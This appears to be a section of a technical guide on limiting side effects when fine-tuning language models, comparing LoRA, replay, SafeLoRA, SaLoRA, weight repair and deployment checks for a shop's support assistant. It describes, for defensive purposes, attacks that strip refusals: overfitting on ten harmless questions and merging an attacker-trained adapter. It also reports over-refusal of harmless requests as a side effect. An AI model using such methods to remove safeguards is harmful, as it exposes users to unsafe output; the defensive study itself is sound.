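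Choosing LoRA over full fine-tuning is a safeguard for some tasks. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, trained Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each and tested them on nine others. Full fine-tuning lowered the score by at least 3 points in 30 of the 126 comparisons. LoRA at rank 16 avoided about 86% of this damage on average and reached about 95% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on the target tasks. But it also missed nearly all of the 55 improvements that full fine-tuning produced by accident on other tests.

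Lowering LoRA's rank is a less dependable way to reduce side effects. Kalajdzievski found the same relation between learning and forgetting at every rank, and Taraghi and colleagues' LoRA models became slightly safer as the rank rose. Tan, Du and Feng found that LoRA stores less when restricted to the attention matrices, but this restriction doesn't stop it from memorising old prices. If the shop adapts two 4096 by 4096 attention matrices in each of a model's 32 layers at rank 16, the adapter has about 8.4 million parameters. At half a bit per parameter, it could still hold some 400,000 prices.

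Stopping training early doesn't reliably preserve a model's refusals of harmful requests. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-8B, safety collapsed late in LoRA training. But Vishnubhotla and colleagues' four LoRA models generally became more harmful in the first two passes through the data and safer again later. After five passes, their two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, though some of this recovery may come from answers that were too short to be harmful.

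Training for many passes over very few examples can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, reproduced an attack that uses full fine-tuning on just ten harmless questions, in two stages with different answers, for 20 to 30 passes in total. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 74% to 6% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 100% to 22% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The attack deliberately overfits the model, so ordinary training should do less damage, but a team with only a few dozen tickets should be wary of training on them repeatedly until the format is perfect.

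### Adding examples of the behaviour to keep

Developers can also keep training the model on its old behaviour while teaching it the new task. Researchers in continual learning, the study of how to train one model on a sequence of tasks, have developed several ways to do this. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) applied them to refusals.

They first trained LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that only looked harmful. They then used LoRA at rank 8 to teach it school mathematics, the classification of film reviews, or programming. The main methods work as follows:

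- Dark experience replay (DER) stores some safety examples with the scores that the safe model gave to each possible token. During training on the new task, it penalises the squared difference between the current scores and the stored ones.
- A-GEM also stores safety examples, but uses them to check each update. If an update would make the model worse on them, A-GEM removes the part of the update that conflicts.
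- Learning without forgetting (LwF) needs no safety examples. It keeps the model's last internal vectors close to those of the safe model on the new task's own data.
- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how much each weight matters for safety and penalises changes to the important ones.

The table gives the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, then the accuracy on the new task. All the training data here was harmless.

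| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 66.0%, 24.8% | 6.2%, 95.4% | 46.4%, 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5%, 22.0% | 0.7%, 94.4% | 0.5%, 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9%, 22.6% | 1.6%, 95.4% | 0.4%, 20.7% |
| LwF | 2.7%, 20.4% | 2.1%, 94.5% | 4.3%, 18.9% |
| EWC | 44.8%, 23.8% | 1.6%, 92.2% | 8.7%, 8.5% |

Replay worked very well, even with stored examples equal to only 5% of the new data. Alssum and colleagues report that DER and A-GEM lowered scores on the new task by less than two points, although DER lost 2.8 points in mathematics. That loss could be due to chance, since the test had 500 problems. EWC did badly, leaving the mathematics model unsafe and more than halving the programming score.

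The 66% for ordinary LoRA is probably much higher than most developers would see. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to only 7% of unsafe prompts after LoRA training on the same mathematics problems. Its developers had given it extensive safety training, whereas Alssum and colleagues' model had learned to refuse from a single small dataset. Replay therefore had more damage to prevent in their experiment than it would in a typical chat model.

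Safety examples can also make a model refuse harmless requests. When 10% of the mathematics data was harmful, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% for ordinary LoRA.

Training examples protect only the behaviour they contain, so refusals to build weapons won't teach an assistant to keep a customer's address private. To cover its own risks, the shop could save the base model's good answers to other kinds of request, such as plain letters, database lookups and questions about another customer's order. Mixing a few hundred of these into the tickets would help preserve the model's existing good behaviour. Fraser and colleagues found that training on a model's own answers did relatively little harm, which suggests that such examples are fairly safe to add.

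General data can dilute safety data, however. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used full fine-tuning to teach Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to refuse disguised harmful requests. Training on 4,000 safety examples alone cut the success rate of such requests on one test from 40% to almost zero, but it also lowered the model's mathematics score from 71.2% to 60.4%. Adding 12,000 general examples recovered only one point in mathematics, and the success rate of harmful requests rose to 16%.

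LoRA training on the safety examples alone did better, with a success rate of 8% and a mathematics score of 70.2%. Mou and colleagues therefore suggest using such an adapter as a detachable safety patch. The patch had a larger side effect on Mistral-7B, which lost 6% of its score on a general-knowledge test. The researchers tested the patch on chat models without a format adapter, so it is uncertain whether it would work alongside the shop's format adapter.

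Adapters can change each other's effects. Li, Liu and colleagues merged a harmless adapter on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with one that an attacker had trained to remove refusals. Accuracy on the harmless task hardly changed, but refusals of jailbreak prompts fell from 99% to 9%. A developer who combines two adapters has to test the combination, even if each adapter has passed testing on its own.

### Changing the training objective

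A developer can also keep the data and change what training rewards. One option is to add the KL divergence from the base model to the loss:

L = L_task + λ · KL

A larger penalty weight λ keeps the model closer to its old behaviour. If the penalty applies to the support tickets, it also discourages the JSON format, because the base model would have answered in prose. Applying it to other prompts avoids this conflict. Soligo, Turner and colleagues used a similar approach to confine bad advice to medicine.

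*Objective Matters* compares this penalty with five other objectives, all with LoRA at rank 16. One of them, ORPO, combines ordinary supervised training with a comparison between a good and a bad answer. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on 800,000 tokens of school mathematics, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) succeeded least often with ORPO, at 8.7%. But the ORPO model solved only 60.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 73.5% for another method whose jailbreak rate was 9.3%. ORPO also had an advantage in its data, because its training pairs identified which answers were unsafe.

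Averaged over all amounts of data, the results give weaker support for changing the training objective. On the mathematics dataset, jailbreaks succeeded 8.5% of the time after ordinary supervised training, 6.8% with ORPO and 11.5% with the KL penalty. On the other three datasets, the success rates for all six objectives were between 10.8% and 12.4%, with overlapping intervals. For a short run on a few thousand tickets, a lower learning rate or better data would probably help more than a new objective.

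The shop could also exclude the tokens for every price and refund period in the old replies from the loss. Training would then no longer push the model to produce those values, but would still teach it to produce the braces and field names. Replacing the old values with correct ones from a supplied record would be better, because it would also give the model practice in reading the record.

### SafeLoRA and SaLoRA

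SafeLoRA modifies an adapter after training. Many developers publish both a raw model, trained only to predict text, and an aligned model, trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. SafeLoRA subtracts the raw weights from the aligned weights and uses the difference to estimate which directions in weight space matter for safety. For each adapted matrix, it projects the LoRA update onto the space defined by this difference. If the projection differs greatly from the original update, SafeLoRA replaces the update with the projection.

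For example, suppose SafeLoRA uses a cosine similarity threshold of 0.5, and the difference between the aligned and raw weights points along (1, 0). The update (3, 1) projects to (3, 0), and the similarity between the two is 0.95, so SafeLoRA leaves the update unchanged. The update (1, 3) projects to (1, 0), with a similarity of 0.32, so SafeLoRA replaces it with (1, 0). This removes the update's second component, including anything in it that the task needed.

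The update (−3, 1) also passes because its similarity to its own projection is 0.95, even though it moves the weights back towards the raw model. The similarity measures how much of an update lies along the safety direction, but not which way the update points along it.

SafeLoRA needs no data or further training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested it on the same four models as ordinary LoRA. The earlier result for Llama-3.1-8B, where most of the gain in mathematics disappeared, came from the version with the fewest harmful answers. The most accurate version gives a much better result. Each cell below shows task accuracy, then the share of harmful answers.

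| Model and task | LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 68.5%, 6.9% | 67.8%, 3.2% | 49.7%, 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 74.1%, 3.6% | 69.9%, 6.7% | 67.7%, 3.3% |
| Qwen-3-4B, mathematics | 72.8%, 8.5% | 79.1%, 6.9% | 78.1%, 6.6% |
| Qwen-3-8B, science | 77.7%, 5.7% | 75.9%, 9.7% | 67.8%, 6.6% |

The first two columns of results give the fairest comparison, since both contain versions chosen for accuracy. Comparing the safest SafeLoRA version with LoRA favours SafeLoRA, because the LoRA version was not chosen for safety. The most accurate SafeLoRA version was less harmful than LoRA in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and more harmful in the other five. It was also less accurate than LoRA in 11 of the 16, mostly by under two points. SafeLoRA is worth trying on a model whose refusals have weakened, but it can make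 both safety and accuracy worse, as it did for Qwen-3-8B on science.

SaLoRA acts during training instead. It uses harmful prompts to find the internal directions that matter for safety, and keeps LoRA's changes at right angles to them. If the safety direction is (0, 1) and an adapter would add (2, 1), SaLoRA allows only (2, 0). SafeLoRA pushes updates towards a safety space, but the two methods are not opposites because they define that space differently. SaLoRA 's definition uses the model's activity on harmful prompts, while SafeLoRA's uses a difference in weights.

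To test SaLoRA, Li, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models for one pass over 5,000 harmless Alpaca examples, then counted how many of 100 harmful requests each model refused.

| Model | Before training | Plain LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 82% | 95% | 99% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 100% | 99% | 99% |

Plain LoRA made the Llama model refuse more and left the Qwen model almost unchanged, so SaLoRA had no real damage to prevent. The comparison therefore doesn't support the survey's claim that SaLoRA preserves safety. Even SaLoRA's four-point lead on Llama could be chance. If the two methods differed on only four requests and SaLoRA refused all four, equally good methods would still produce a split that uneven one time in eight. The results also don't show whether the models started refusing harmless requests. SaLoRA offers little protection against harmful training data.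 When 5% of the data was harmful, it raised refusals only from 4% to 16% on Llama and from 6% to 12% on Qwen.

### Repairing the weights after training

Spectral repair removes the weaker parts of the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned ones and use singular value decomposition to split each matrix of changes into rank-one pieces. They keep only the pieces whose singular value is above a threshold, which for a square matrix is about 2.86 times the median singular value. The theory is that the strong pieces encode the task and the many weak ones are mostly noise from training on small random batches.

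In the fully fine-tuned models, this repair recovered 81% of the damage on average and kept 97% of the accuracy on the target tasks. The most extreme case was Qwen3.5-4B, whose score on school mathematics fell from 93.0% to 1.1% after training on medical questions. The repair recovered 88% of that loss, which would bring the score to about 82%. Because the repair only removes weak changes, it can't have taught the model mathematics again, so the model must have kept most of the ability.

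The repair only partly restored refusals in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Training the model to work out what pronouns refer to had lowered its refusals of harmful requests from 88.0% to 75.5%, and the repair raised them to 84.0%. On a finer measure of how harmful the answers were, the repair undid only about half of the increase in harmfulness from training. Qwen3.5-4B's refusals rose from 95.0% to 99.5% after medical training, and the repair lowered them to 91.5%, below where they started.

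This method can't repair an ordinary LoRA adapter. A rank-16 update to a 4096 by 4096 matrix has at most 16 nonzero singular values, so the median and the threshold are both zero and the method removes nothing. LoRA's problem also seems to come from the strongest components of the update rather than the weakest. Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced forgetting by weakening the strongest new components, which makes their repair more promising for adapters.

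An even simpler repair moves all the weights part of the way back to the base model. For LoRA, this means multiplying BA by a number such as 0.8 when the model runs. In Abro and Tahir's fully fine-tuned models, averaging the old and new weights undid 76% of the damage and kept about 97% of the target accuracy. The shop can try several multipliers in an afternoon without retraining, though it would have to check that the JSON stays valid with each one.

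### Different prompts for training and use

Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-Tuning*, propose leaving the safety prompt, a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests, out of fine-tuning and adding it at deployment. A model that always sees the prompt followed by ordinary helpful answers during training may learn to be helpful whenever the prompt is present. Leaving the prompt out of training may let it keep working as it did in the base model.

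The operator sends the safety prompt with every message, so neither the model nor any software has to recognise the task. The method assumes that the model will keep the trained format when the prompt changes, which isn't certain, because small differences between training and test prompts can disrupt it. The shop should leave only the general safety instruction out of the training prompts and keep the refund rules in, because the model needs practice with varied refund rules.

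In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for an unwanted trait, such as flattery, and leave it out at deployment. They hope the model will learn to show the trait only when asked. They must know in advance which trait the data might teach.

*Objective Matters* recommends inoculation prompting as a practical default, which reached 73.5% in mathematics with a jailbreak rate of 9.3%. But averaged over all amounts of mathematics data, jailbreaks succeeded slightly more often with inoculation prompting (10.1%) than with ordinary training (8.5%). It also did nothing to stop the increase in agreement with manipulative or callous statements.

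Inoculation raises another concern when the training data is harmless. In this experiment, half of the training prompts asked for bad behaviour, such as a logical fallacy, while the answers apparently stayed correct. The model may therefore have learned to ignore bad instructions. That would help against jailbreaks, but an assistant that learns to ignore parts of its prompt might also ignore a changed refund rule. For the shop, inoculation makes more sense where the data shows the unwanted trait. For example, the shop could add "Use last year's prices" to the training prompt for a ticket that quotes those prices. Nobody seems to have tested whether this keeps old prices out of later answers.

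### Switching the adapter off

The operator can turn an adapter off when a message falls outside the target task, just as ProMoT's soft prompt can be removed. The operator then needs a way to tell whether a message belongs to the task, such as a small classifier, keywords or the part of the website the message comes from.

Suppose the shop gets 10,000 messages a day, of which 500 aren't support questions, and its classifier is wrong 2% of the time. The adapter runs on only 10 of those 500 messages, but the classifier also turns it off for 190 real support questions, whose answers may arrive in a format that the shop's programs can't read. A simple rule, such as always using the adapter in the order-help form, may cause fewer errors than a classifier.

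*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning lowered general abilities by 33.2 points on average. It also describes questions that combine a trained skill with a general one, such as a request to solve a mathematics problem and write the solution in lowercase letters only. A switch that chooses either the original or the fine-tuned model for the whole request can fail on either part.

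Switching also doesn't prevent side effects within the target task. The adapter has to be on when a customer asks for a refund, which is when it might apply the old 30-day rule. The shop could instead switch by stage. The base model would read the policy, query the database and write an answer in plain words, and the model with the adapter would only convert that answer to JSON. This removes the need to recognise the task, though the second stage could still alter a price or date while copying it. It also requires a second run of the model for each reply.

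If the shop only wants the format, it may not need an adapter. Software that runs open models can often block any token that would break a given JSON structure. This guarantees valid JSON, although the values inside it can still be wrong.

### Permissions and rule checks

Protections outside the model work the same way whatever an adapter has learned. Permissions in the order database can keep the assistant from looking up another customer's address, but they can't remove an address the adapter memorised from old tickets. The developers still have to delete personal data before training.

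Rule checks in code suit decisions that depend on a few known facts. The shop can store the refund period in one place, and its software can insert the number into the prompt and check each decision against it. If the record shows that a customer bought a kettle 20 days ago and the period is 14 days, the software blocks an approval, whatever the model wrote. The software can also fill in the price field from the current price list.

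The check has to cover the message to the customer as well as the JSON. It is safest for the software to write the sentence that states the decision and the model to write the rest. Code is less useful when a rule needs judgement, such as deciding whether a customer's description means a lamp is faulty. Those cases can go to a member of staff when the refund is large.

### A plan for the support assistant

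The shop should first test the base model with a good prompt and enforced JSON, because an unnecessary adapter can only add side effects. If the answers still aren't good enough, the developers can remove personal data and old prices from the tickets, attach the records that the replies depend on, and add the paired refund rules described earlier. They can then mix in a small share of the base model's own answers to other requests.

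A team fine-tuning a model to answer support questions could use LoRA at a moderate rank, try several learning rates and save a version after each pass through the training data. They should set limits before they see any results. For instance, they might require valid JSON in 99% of replies, a flip rate within two points of the base model's and no significant rise in privacy failures. They would then choose the version that does best on support questions among those that meet all the limits. If refusals have weakened, they can try a lower adapter strength or SafeLoRA before retraining.

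The chosen version then goes through a release test on new prompts, in the same set-up that customers will use. The developers need to repeat the parts of this test that a later change could affect:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New adapter, or a second adapter added | Everything |
| New base model | Everything, with and without the adapter, since the baseline has changed |
| New refund rule | The flip test with the new rule, and the check in code |
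| Edited prompt or renamed tool | Valid JSON, tool calls and the flip test |
| New price list | Prices in both the JSON and the message, with last year's list also present |
| Reasoning or temperature changed | Everything that depends on the model's answers |

The full test may take a day, so the shop could also automatically run a set of about 100 prompts after every small edit. This would catch a broken format or a tool that the assistant has stopped calling. It would usually miss a failure that happens once in a thousand conversations, so the shop should also log the replies that its rule checks block. If blocked refunds jump after a change, the developers can switch the adapter off and go back to the previous version while they look for the cause.
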